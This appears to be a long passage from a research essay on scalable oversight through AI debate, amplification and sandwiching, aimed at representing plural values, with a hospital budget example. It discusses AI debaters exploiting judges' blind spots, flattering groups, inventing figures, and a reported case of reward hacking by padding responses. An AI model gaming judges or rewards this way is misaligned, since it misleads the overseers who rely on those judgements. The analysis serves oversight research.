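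The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, compared with 6 to 17% in those that stayed unresolved. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or a model that adopts a verdict may also borrow the arguments for it. Either way, the dilemmas were chosen because people disagreed about them, so the models' near-consensus is a poor guide to what people would conclude.

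People's political opinions can also move a lot in one conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it. Conversations in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

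Supporters and opponents of a policy would end up closer together after such conversations if they all heard the case for the same side. But nobody argued the opposite case, so the result is better evidence about consultancy than about debate. Two equally good AI debaters might have no net effect on people's views, or might leave people better informed but just as divided. The ratings also don't show whether people changed their factual beliefs or their values. If values often change, the equilibrium calculated earlier for judges with fixed values won't describe real debates.

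Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how much information it supplied and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the human debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Word limits might therefore keep an AI debate short enough for a judge to take in, but they would also exclude some true and relevant points.

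Groups can also become friendlier without agreeing. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot. It distinguishes participants' own positions from their warmth towards each party and their beliefs about how far apart the parties were. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 people, had four kinds of outcome, all about attitudes to the other side, such as empathy and political intolerance. If a town's residents became friendlier in these ways, their budget meeting might be easier, but they could still split 40, 35 and 25.

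### Two reasons to use a panel

One response to a debate that leaves judges divided is to add more judges, though a panel that reliably cancels out its members' errors may do a poor job of representing people who want different things.

Voudouris and colleagues argue for diverse juries as a way to reduce errors, since a debater that has found one judge's blind spot may still fail to persuade the others. But according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they also predict that adding jurors would not remove biases that all the jurors share.

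How far a panel reduces error can be calculated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, says that the variance of a panel's error scales as

(1/K) ε(1 − ε) [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, doubling the panel halves the variance. If ρ is 1, the panel is no better than one judge. It follows that K judges are worth K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones.

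*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated the correlation ρ by sampling the same AI judge several times. On one benchmark, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones, and a panel of any size to at most 1.05. At 0.68, seven are equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent either. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three different judges reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

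So adding AI judges is a weak defence against exploitation unless someone can find ones that make different mistakes. Adding human judges seems more promising because voting among them produced gains, although that evidence comes from one experiment with small panels.

Now suppose the panel is there to represent the town. The supporters of more nurses will give similar verdicts because they have similar values. Those shared verdicts are the information the panel exists to collect, though they may look like correlated error. Weighting votes by confidence, which gave the most accurate human verdicts, would distort this information by giving more influence to people who are surer of themselves. If the drug's supporters report 90% confidence and everyone else reports 60%, the drug's share of the vote rises from 40% to 50%, while the screening's share falls from 35% to 29% and the nurses' share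 from 25% to 21%.

Simulated people raise a similar problem, since they may judge more accurately than the people they imitate but not reach the same verdicts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew these details, the simulated judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. The higher accuracy is useful if the aim is to catch false claims. But when the simulated judges saw the same debates as the people, they gave the same verdict only 66.1% of the time. Judges without any persona matched the people's verdicts about as often, at 67.9%.

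The hospital might do best with two panels. The first would settle factual questions, such as how many illnesses the screening would prevent, and the hospital could choose and weight its members for accuracy. The second, a random sample of residents with equal votes, would hear the first panel's findings and say what the hospital should fund. The first panel could still influence the second by choosing which facts to report.

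### A before-and-after test

No experiment described above compares how far debate reduces factual disagreement with how far it reduces disagreement about values. The following test, which is original, would do so:

1. Researchers recruit two groups who tend to disagree about a topic, and sort people by an earlier survey of general attitudes. If they sorted people by their answers to the test questions, some would end up in the wrong group through a careless answer, and their more considered answer later would look like convergence.
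2. For each topic, the researchers write a factual question with a known answer and a value question that states the relevant facts. The hospital's factual question might be "Would the screening prevent at least 200 serious illnesses a year?" The value question would give the true effects of all three options and ask which one the hospital should fund.
3. Everyone answers both questions privately.
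4. A random half of each group reads a debate on the topic. The other half reads a debate of the same length about something unrelated.
5. Everyone answers the questions again, still privately, before any discussion.

The measure is the total variation distance between the two groups' answers. A fall in this distance among people who read the relevant debate, minus any fall among the others, estimates how far the debate brought the groups together. Suppose the results were as follows:

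| Question | Distance before | After the relevant debate | After the unrelated debate | Reduction due to the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Value | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

These invented figures would mean that debate removed about two-thirds of the factual disagreement and a fifth of the disagreement about values. A system trained on these judges would still need a way to handle several views.

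The reduction for values is small, so detecting it would take a large sample. With 400 people from each group in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question is about 3.5 percentage points. Each estimate of the debate's effect combines four such differences, so its standard error is about 7 points if they are independent. Asking the same people before and after the debate should reduce this error, but the researchers would still need many topics to distinguish a reduction of 0.08 from zero.

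They should also report how each group moved. If both groups shifted ten points towards the drug, the distance between them would stay the same even though the town's informed judgement had changed. Some participants may refuse to believe the facts stated in the value question. Asking participants to repeat the figures and say whether they accept them would show how much factual disagreement had affected the answers.

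### Telling learning from manipulation

A smaller distance between judges is a good sign only if they learned something. On factual questions, we can check this directly against the answer key, because learning moves people towards the truth and corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Without the answer key, the one-sided advice that brought the Claude Sonnet 4 judges together would have looked like a success.

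A stricter standard also requires people to change their beliefs by the right amount. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an unbiased judge who starts with accurate prior probabilities and updates them on each piece of evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the screening would prevent 200 illnesses, and the debate reveals one trial result that is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The resident's odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or a probability of about 56%. If the resident now says 90%, the debater's manner has probably influenced the answer. The calculation needs an agreed figure for the strength of the evidence, so it suits simple questions best.

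Questions of value have no known correct answers or likelihoods to check verdicts against, but experimenters can still vary things that shouldn't matter. They could randomly decide which side speaks second, uses more jargon or has the stronger model as its debater, and see whether the verdicts change. If residents favour whichever option has the wordier advocate, their agreement is little evidence of the options' merits. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' experiment provides a template, provided that the opponent is allowed to reply.

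A second check is whether a changed value carries over to other cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this for facts by asking some judges about a related subtopic after the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. To test it for values, one could ask a resident who now says that preventing an illness matters as much as treating one to choose between funding road safety and ambulances. If the resident ignores prevention there, the debate may have persuaded them to support the screening without changing the principle they cite for it.

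The experimenters could also show people the best reply to whatever persuaded them, explain the techniques the debaters used, and ask for their view again a month later. People who reject their new view once they understand how they came to hold it were probably manipulated. It is harder to tell whether those who keep it were manipulated, because beliefs produced by manipulation can last, and people tend to defend positions they have announced.

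Some cases will remain unclear after all these checks. A resident may switch to the drug after reading about one patient's last months, and admit that the story moved them more than any figure. The story may have exploited the resident's sympathy, or the resident may have learned from it what the survival figures mean for a patient. Two careful experimenters could disagree about which happened, and their disagreement might itself be about values.

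## Overton pluralism as the aim of oversight

If residents still disagree after hearing the arguments, the hospital could ask for a system that sets out every reasonable view and leaves the choice to the board. Ordinary debate gives a system little reason to be Overton-pluralistic in this way, even though it airs both sides of a question. A better approach is to change the question the debaters argue about.

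### Why airing both sides is not enough

The town has three views about the budget, but a debate between two systems can open with at most two of them and often opens with only one. In the town with the cycle, optimal debaters recommend the drug, the screening and the nurses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so both make the same recommendation in 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 38% of debates. On average, the two opening answers cover 54% of the town's views. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, both debaters always recommend it, so the opening answers cover only a third of the views.

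An experimenter can prevent this by assigning the debaters opposite answers, as Rahman and colleagues did with COVID-19 claims. But then somebody has to choose the two answers, and the third view is still missing. A debater may bring it up later, but only if it helps them win. The drug's advocate has no reason to make a good case for the nurses unless that weakens the case for the screening.

The user may never see the record, because the usual plan is to deploy only the opening answer. The hospital could publish the record, but readers would see the arguments that persuaded the judge, which may not be the reasons that matter most to each view's supporters.

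Training could also make the opening answer narrower. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews research on why language models give less varied answers than people do. It reports that studies most consistently identify post-training as the cause. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The review did not study debate, which is a form of post-training, but a version of debate that rewards one recommendation seems more likely to add to the narrowing than to reverse it.

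### A debate about completeness

The following design is original and untested. The debate question changes from "What should the hospital fund?" to "Which answers to that question are reasonable?" One debater, the proposer, gives a list of answers. The opponent may then challenge one answer, arguing either that it is reasonable but missing from the list or that it is listed but unreasonable. The judge decides whether that answer meets a standard the hospital has fixed in advance. The opponent wins if the challenge succeeds, and the proposer wins if it fails.

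Suppose the judge can apply the standard correctly to any single view, and the opponent finds a fault whenever there is one. If the list omits a view in the Overton window or includes one outside it, the opponent names that view and wins. Otherwise, every challenge fails. The proposer can therefore be sure of winning only by giving the whole window and nothing else, which is how Sorensen and colleagues define an Overton-pluralistic response.

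The dispute stays short because the proposer has claimed that every possible answer is on the list if and only if it is reasonable, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. Similarly, in the prime-counting debate, the opponent only has to point to the half of the range with the wrong count. The judge never has to decide whether nurses are a better use of the money than the drug.

Suppose the hospital counts a view as reasonable if at least 10% of residents put it first, or if there is suggestive evidence for it. The table shows how three lists would fare, assuming there is no evidence for a new car park.

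| Proposer's list | Opponent's best challenge | Winner | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, screening | The list omits the nurses, whom 25% put first | Opponent | 0.67 | 1 |
| Drug, screening, nurses, car park | Nobody put the car park first | Opponent | 1 | 0.75 |
| Drug, screening, nurses | None succeeds | Proposer | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns use formulas from Wu and Bodhwani. If O_M is the set of views in the model's response and O_H is the set that people support, then

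Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

Letting the opponent challenge omissions rewards the proposer for covering more answers. If those were the only challenges allowed, the proposer would list every answer it could think of. Letting the opponent also challenge the answers that are included rewards the proposer for listing valid ones.

This design avoids the problems of ordinary debate. If both debaters would give the same list, no views are left out, because the list contains them all. The debate can follow a single branch, because one fault is enough to decide it. The deployed opening answer is the list itself, so it also contains all the views.

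The design also turns much of a dispute about values into one about facts. A supporter of the drug can check as well as anyone else whether 25% of residents put the nurses first. This works only if judges apply the standard instead of their own opinions. Suppose the hospital instead asked a randomly chosen resident whether a view is reasonable, and a share r of the town would say yes. If the opponent challenges the proposer's choice to include or omit that view, the proposer loses with probability r for omitting it and 1 − r for including it, so it does best to include only the views that more than half of the town considers reasonable. If 60% thought it unreasonable to spend the money on nurses, the system would learn to leave that option out, even though it is the first choice of a quarter of the residents.

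Both debaters could also exploit the wording. A proposer might write that "some residents have other priorities" and claim to have covered the nurses. An opponent might object that a list that includes nurses omits night nurses. Dividing a view more finely can also push it below the threshold. If the nurses' supporters are split into groups of 9, 8 and 8 percent by which wards they want to staff, no group reaches it. The hospital therefore needs a rule for when two statements express the same view, and the best evidence is probably whether their supporters recognise their own view in both.

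The opponent also has to know about the missing view. A copy of the proposer may have the same blind spots, so it would help to use a different model or to let the opponent search residents' comments. The judge should have the poll results too, because an opponent could invent a percentage, just as a critic facing a weakened judge invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

### Thresholds, false balance and refuted views

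The definition of a reasonable answer lets the hospital set the threshold. A threshold of 2% could admit up to fifty views, even if each resident had only one first choice, and few board members would read a list that long. Someone accountable to the town, such as the board, should choose the threshold and publish it before training, because anyone who can set it afterwards can exclude a view they dislike.

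Some reviewers instead require a fixed minimum number of views. Under the guidelines in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), reviewers fail an answer that ignores opposing mainstream perspectives without good reason, but because answers have to be short, they accept any answer that presents two or more. An answer that listed the drug and the screening would pass. This may be a sensible minimum for a short answer, but it doesn't test whether the answer is complete.

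Poll errors matter most near the threshold. In a poll of 1,000 residents, the standard error on 10% is about 0.9 percentage points, and a view with exactly 10% support will fall below the threshold about half the time. The hospital could treat any view that polls between 8% and 12% as undecided and let neither kind of challenge succeed.

A complete list can still create false balance between weak and strong views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. This would fit the design, because the opponent could also win by finding a misstatement. That would correct the figures, but some readers will skip them and others will take popularity as a sign of merit. The problem is worse when the evidence is against a popular view.

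Readers' impressions of balance are a poor substitute for this check. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a model can seem neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that leaves out minority views. When they compared models' coverage on political questions with another study's ratings of perceived political slant, models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

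A view that debate refutes is a harder case. Suppose 15% of residents want the hospital to buy a scanner because they think it detects cancer early, but the debaters show that it doesn't, and support falls to 4%. Removing the scanner from the list seems like a gain, because people who can't evaluate the trials need oversight to catch such errors. But the 15% would get no explanation of why their view was missing, and some of them may also have wanted the scanner for another reason, such as shorter waiting times. The judge may also have been wrong to accept the refutation.

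Peter and colleagues similarly object to narrower output only when it limits the range of knowledge that people can reach. They accept other narrowing because post-training should make models more accurate and less toxic.

On balance, it seems better to keep a refuted view in a separate part of the answer, next to the claim that failed, for as long as many people still hold it. The opponent could also challenge the judgment that the view is refuted. If enough supporters to pass the threshold have reasons that don't depend on the failed claim, the view should stay on the main list. Including refuted views makes the answer longer, but it gives people who hold them a chance to see what is wrong with them.

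### Answering by perspective and then merging

With amplification, the hospital could start from the separate trees for the drug, the screening and the nurses, and add a final step that merges their conclusions and reasons into a single response.

Feng and colleagues' Modular Pluralism (2024) has a similar structure, combining a general language model with smaller models that each represent a community. Fu, Son and Bogunovic built a version to compare with their own method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). They trained community models on six collections of text and had a larger model merge the models' contributions.

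Community models and amplification trees differ mainly in where each perspective comes from. A community model learns from text associated with its community, so it may have little to draw on when a question is new. An amplification tree applies a particular person's judgement to the question directly, which takes much more human work but should suit questions that no community has written about.

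Both methods can only merge the perspectives they start with. Wu and Bodhwani say that a modular design "moves the coverage problem upstream", because no later weighting can restore a perspective that has no component. If the hospital builds trees only for the drug and the screening, coverage can't exceed two-thirds, however well it merges them.

The merging step can also lose views. To keep its answer coherent, a model might leave out the nurses' view, or blend all three views into a call for "balanced investment" that no resident supports. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of perspectives drawn from arguments, notes that evaluation has to balance coverage of viewpoints against coherence.

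A completeness debate could check the merged answer for omissions. The opponent would first compare the answer with the trees, in which amplification would supply the reasoning behind each view. This should reveal anything the merging had dropped. The opponent would then look for residents whose views have no tree, which is harder but addresses the weakness that Wu and Bodhwani identify.

### What OvertonBench measures

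Early tests of Overton pluralism were fairly simple. Lake and colleagues (2024) asked yes-or-no questions and counted how many responses included both perspectives. By that measure, any debate with assigned sides would count as complete. The evaluation of Modular Pluralism checked responses for values from a prepared list and compared pairs of responses on how pluralistic they seemed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that neither test estimates the full range of views.

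Their own benchmark, OvertonBench (December 2025), gets the range from people. They recruited 1,209 people in the United States, in a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and was also politically representative. Each person answered three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, on topics such as gun control, and 45 were about subjects such as family, work and religion. For each question, participants did three things:

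1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They read responses from eight language models and rated how well each one represented their view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten answers by other people.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for public deliberation, identifies viewpoints by grouping participants who vote alike. It chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the response is at least 4. A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions.

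The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Only Gemma 3 27B, which came last, differed reliably from the average. Rankings depended on the subject, with DeepSeek V3 scoring lowest on the political questions and highest on the rest. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.48 on the weighted version of the score, so the models covered popular views somewhat better.

They also scored all eight models together, counting a viewpoint as covered if any response covered it, and got 0.687. This is a concern for completeness debates, because an opponent that could name only the views covered in these responses would never raise the other 31%. An opponent trained to look for omissions might find more of the missing views, but no one has tested that.

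The low scores partly reflect how small a viewpoint can be. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could create a group of one. On the question about gay conversion therapy, it found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two, for a score of 0.15, but 82% of the participants held those two. The other 11 viewpoints therefore had about one person each. With the hospital's 10% threshold, all 11 would fall outside the Overton window, and the same response would score 1. The weighted score of 0.82 better reflects how many people the response represented.

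OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity, so a response that added three views nobody held would score no lower unless the additions made participants feel less well represented. PLURALEVAL, which Mundada and colleagues published in 2026, takes its evidence from crowd discussions "in the wild". Wu and Bodhwani describe both as concrete ways to build and test sets of viewpoints from human evidence. They advise users of either one to check who supplied and validated the views, and what rules determine whether two statements match. For PLURALEVAL, it would also be worth asking who joins such discussions, since people who post may not represent those who don't.

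### The automated judge and newer models

Because human studies are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a participant's own answer and their ratings of seven responses, and predicted their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70-point error from using the average of the other seven ratings.

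They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time before recalculating the ranking, so the other seven models still had human ratings. Ranking all eight predicted scores against the eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. This low figure is mostly due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the participants ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

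The human scores on these questions were close together, between 0.22 and 0.36, so even small errors by the judge can change the models' ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down the candidate models, then testing the remaining ones with people. That is reasonable if the developer keeps enough candidates. Using the judge as a training reward would be riskier, because the model could learn to produce whatever makes the judge overrate a response.

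The judge has also scored some newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models tested. Fu and colleagues report 0.44 for GPT-5.4 across both sets of questions, but they prompted it to give several perspectives and used an adjusted version of the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would beat the earlier models with human raters.

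### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues also used coverage as a training reward. Each situation in their data has at least five reference perspectives, which language models wrote and people reviewed. The model being trained lists its own perspectives and then summarises them for the user. A second model pairs each listed perspective with the reference it most resembles, using each reference only once. The reward gives up to 1.5 points for the share of references matched, up to 0.3 for making the listed perspectives distinct from one another, and up to 0.2 for following the format.

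This training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2 on a test of how well responses expressed the reference perspectives, without any instruction to be pluralistic. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives, as did the version of Modular Pluralism tested. The gains were smaller on the adjusted OvertonBench questions, where the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the original model with explicit instructions. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than both.

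When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer during training. They call this a form of reward hacking, since the model was adding text to raise its coverage. The distinctness reward stopped the growth, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone holds the extra perspectives. If a response matched all five references and added five distinct views that nobody held, it would still receive the full 2 points, although its validity would be 0.5. A completeness debate would penalise this response, because the opponent could challenge any of the five additions.

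Fu and colleagues' reward requires a list of correct perspectives for each training question, and a model gets no credit for a reasonable view that isn't on it. Nobody may be able to write such a list for questions that people can't judge unaided. A completeness debate only needs a judge who can assess one view at a time. Fu and colleagues have shown that their method works at least on their own tests, though, and there is no comparable evidence for the debate. A developer could use their method first, on questions with good reference lists, and keep the debate for harder ones.

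### When participants cannot judge the answers unaided

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that people could answer without specialised knowledge. This makes the ratings easier to trust but leaves out the questions that scalable oversight is meant for. The changes suggested here are original.

The first problem is that grouping people by uninformed votes can sort them by their factual errors. Two residents may both care most about saving lives but vote differently because one wrongly thinks the drug adds years of life, when it adds six weeks. The benchmark would count this as two viewpoints. Participants should therefore learn the relevant facts from independent experts before they write and vote, like the informed panel described earlier. Grouping them both before and after the briefing would show which viewpoints it removed.

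The ratings also need to change, because a resident who wants more nurses can tell whether a response mentions that option but may not know whether it makes the best case for it. The response might say that more nurses would reduce staff workload but leave out good evidence that they would prevent deaths. The resident could still give it a 5, unaware of the omission. The researchers could then show each group the strongest case for its own view, written by someone who shares the view and knows the evidence, and ask for a second rating. Suppose the average ratings from the supporters of the drug, the screening and the nurses were 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2 at first, and 4.5, 4.1 and 3.1 afterwards. Coverage would fall from 1 to 0.67, because the response mentioned the nurses but didn't represent the reasons for choosing them.

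Some reasonable views, like the one about the kidney pill in the earlier example, may have no supporters among the participants. Independent reviewers could add such views to the reference list if the evidence supports them. Coverage of these added views is best reported separately from coverage of the views participants hold, since a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

The completeness debate needs its own test. Researchers could start with carefully checked lists, deliberately remove a reasonable view from some, add an unsupported view to others and leave the rest intact. They would then measure how often the opponent wins against each kind. If it wins 80% of debates against faulty lists and 10% against intact ones, a proposer wins 20% with a faulty list and 90% with an intact one, which is a strong incentive to be complete. If the opponent's figures are 60% and 50%, the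 incentive is weak, probably because judges are accepting spurious challenges. Someone should also check the opponent's wins against intact lists, because the opponent may have found a view that the researchers missed.

Researchers who test whether a debate opponent notices omissions should remove unpopular views from the answers as well as popular ones. An opponent that notices when an answer leaves out a drug may still overlook a missing view held by 10% of a town, and a system trained against that opponent would learn that it can omit such views without being challenged.

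## Steerable pluralism as the aim of oversight

Even with a complete list of views, the hospital board still has to work out what each view implies for the budget. A steerable system could do this by answering from whichever perspective someone names. Of the three forms of pluralism, steerable pluralism probably suits debate and amplification best. It replaces "What should the hospital fund?" with a question like "If preventing illness comes first, what should the hospital fund?" A supporter of the drug can judge answers to the second question without giving up their own values.

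### Why it helps to fix the perspective

When judges vote by their own values, their disagreements reflect what the town wants, but when they all apply the same perspective, most of their disagreements are mistakes, which a larger panel can reduce. If a perspective favours one answer, and each judge is more likely than not to choose it over any alternative, that answer is the Condorcet winner and optimal debaters will always give it. Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires this consistency, as long as the answer changes with the perspective, even though it was a failure when the system was supposed to represent the whole town.

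The judges don't all have to follow their instructions. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, only 25% of residents prefer the nurses to the screening. Suppose the hospital tells randomly chosen residents to judge as a supporter of the nurses would, but only a share c of them do so and the rest vote for what they want themselves. The nurses then win a debate against the screening with probability

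c + 0.25(1 − c),

which is more than half whenever c is above a third. This calculation is original and keeps the earlier assumptions about optimal play. It also assumes that the judges who follow the instruction know what supporters of the nurses would say.

The case for steerable pluralism holds only if the perspective determines the answer, someone can tell whether an answer is faithful to it, and the system does not replace the perspective with a stereotype.

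### Perspectives that leave the answer open

Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a difficult moral question, while a population may disagree about it, so they suggest measuring faithfulness differently in the two cases. For example, a utilitarian who knows all the consequences of the hospital's options should choose whichever does the most good, but the town's nurses may disagree among themselves about what they want.

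Values can also be too vague to settle a question. "Put prevention first" favours the screening over the drug, but it may not help the hospital choose between screening for cancer and vaccinating against flu. If the debaters have to choose one, the option that is easier to defend may win, and the user will think their values required it. A simple remedy is to let a debater answer that the perspective leaves the matter open. Its opponent can win by showing that the perspective does favour one option.

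The user could instead make the perspective more specific, for example by saying how many mild illnesses are as bad as one death. This helps up to a point, but to settle every question this way, the user would have to work out most of what the system was meant to work out. The people who shared the original value may also disagree about the details.

### Three ways to judge whether an answer is faithful

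A developer could get judgements of faithfulness in at least three ways. The comparison of them here is original, and nobody seems to have tested them against one another.

Members of the group act as judges. Supporters of the nurses, for example, judge the debates that train the system to answer as they would. They know their own priorities, including some they have never put into words. But the developer has to recruit judges for every perspective, and some perspectives, such as a school of philosophy, may have hardly any followers in the town. Members of a group also disagree with each other. Debaters who know only which group the judge belongs to will follow its majority, and they can learn to flatter it.

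**Outsiders judge by the group's values.** This is much cheaper, because the same people, or an AI judge, can stand in for every group. Judges may favour their own values, but the calculation above suggests that debate can tolerate a good deal of this. A shared misconception is more dangerous. If most outsiders believe that the nurses' supporters mainly want higher pay for staff, a large panel will reliably reward a pay rise, even if the supporters mainly want safer wards. Simulated judges have a similar problem. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, giving GPT-4o a participant's background and beliefs didn't make its verdicts match that person's any more often.

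**One judge assesses claims about what the perspective implies.** The group's values are written down, and the debaters argue about what follows from them. Suppose the nurses' supporters agree on two principles: people who are already ill come first, and small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to a few. One debater says these principles support hiring ward nurses. The other points out that an outpatient clinic would help 3,000 people who are already ill, compared with 800 for the ward nurses. The judge only has to compare that fact with the principles. Of the three designs, this is the closest to the tasks debate was meant for, and one judge could serve every group.

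The weakness is that the written statement can be incomplete. The nurses' supporters may reject the clinic because they also care about dignity on the wards, which nobody thought to include in the statement. Debaters will search for gaps like this.

| Who judges | Main cost | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | Recruiting judges for every perspective | The group's majority hides its minority, or debaters flatter the group |
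| Outsiders told to use the group's values | Instructions and checks | Judges share a stereotype of the group |
| One judge of what the perspective implies | Writing and revising a statement of values | The statement leaves out something the group cares about |

It seems best to combine these approaches. Members could write the statement, a single judge could use it in most debates, and members who know the evidence could check a sample of the answers. If they reject an answer that follows from their statement, the developer should ask why. The members may have left out a principle, or they may change their minds about one once they see what it implies.

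The same choice arises in amplification. Each group can have its own tree of subquestions, and those that depend on values can go to members of the group, outsiders with instructions, or people working from the statement.

### When the group cannot check the answer

All three designs are harder to carry out when an answer is too complex for the group's own members to evaluate. Suppose the nurses' supporters ask for a staffing plan and receive 300 pages of rotas and forecasts for twelve wards. They know what they want from the plan but can't tell whether it meets those aims. A debate might help if the opponent pointed to one page where the plan leaves a ward without a senior nurse at night, because members could easily judge whether that matters to them. But if the opponent misses the problem, the members probably will too.

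Researchers test whether this kind of help works with an experiment called sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. They choose a task on which a model's abilities fall between those of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, and the researchers then check how closely the results match the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who speak only English might try to train a model to translate into French as well as bilingual people could. Cotra suggested helping the less capable group by splitting up the problem, as amplification does, or by having models explain their work in simpler terms, which she thought could include debate.

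Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of specialised exam questions, or from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They could chat freely with an unreliable AI assistant.

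| Who answered | MMLU accuracy | QuALITY accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. However, each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each for doing far better than the others without help. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real scalable oversight. No experts took part, so the researchers used existing answer keys instead. When the participants' combined vote gave an answer the highest possible confidence, that answer was still wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY.

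Bowman and colleagues' participants also found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, than on questions of fact. This matters for steerable pluralism because working out what a value implies often involves interpretation.

Later results are less encouraging about structured help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which judges who received such help did no better overall than people who simply consulted a strong model. It reports no known case in which a scalable oversight method beat simple consultation in tests with human judges and a modern frontier model. Debate has beaten consultancy mainly in experiments where the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A test of debate should therefore include a comparison group of people who just ask the model.

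*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions to software requests from people who can't fully specify what they want or check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and the aim is for a non-expert's supervision to make it nearly as good as an expert's would. This is closer to the staffing plan, because the standard is what a particular user intended.

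### Sandwiching with several groups

Ordinary sandwiching treats the experts' judgement as the right answer. This works for translation, but experts who favour the drug and experts who favour the nurses may read the staffing plan equally well and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The following version, which is original, gives each group its own experts:

1. Researchers choose questions that take expertise to judge and on which the groups want different things. Each question has several candidate plans.
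2. For each group, they recruit experts who share its values, and ask each expert privately which plan best serves those values.
3. Non-experts from the group make the same choice unaided, after asking the model whatever they like, or after a debate.
4. Outsiders see the same debate. Some have instructions to judge by the group's values, and others judge what follows from the group's written statement.
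5. The researchers measure the total variation distance between each set of judgements and those of the group's experts.

Steps 3 and 4 compare the three designs directly. The researchers should also measure the distance to the other groups' experts to find out whether the help informed people or replaced their values.

Suppose there are three staffing plans. Experts who favour the nurses split 10, 20 and 70 percent across the plans, and experts who favour the drug split 70, 20 and 10 percent. The table shows invented results for non-experts who favour the nurses.

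| Condition | How the non-experts divide | Distance from their own experts | Distance from the drug's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a good debate | 15%, 25%, 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| After a misleading debate | 55%, 20%, 25% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

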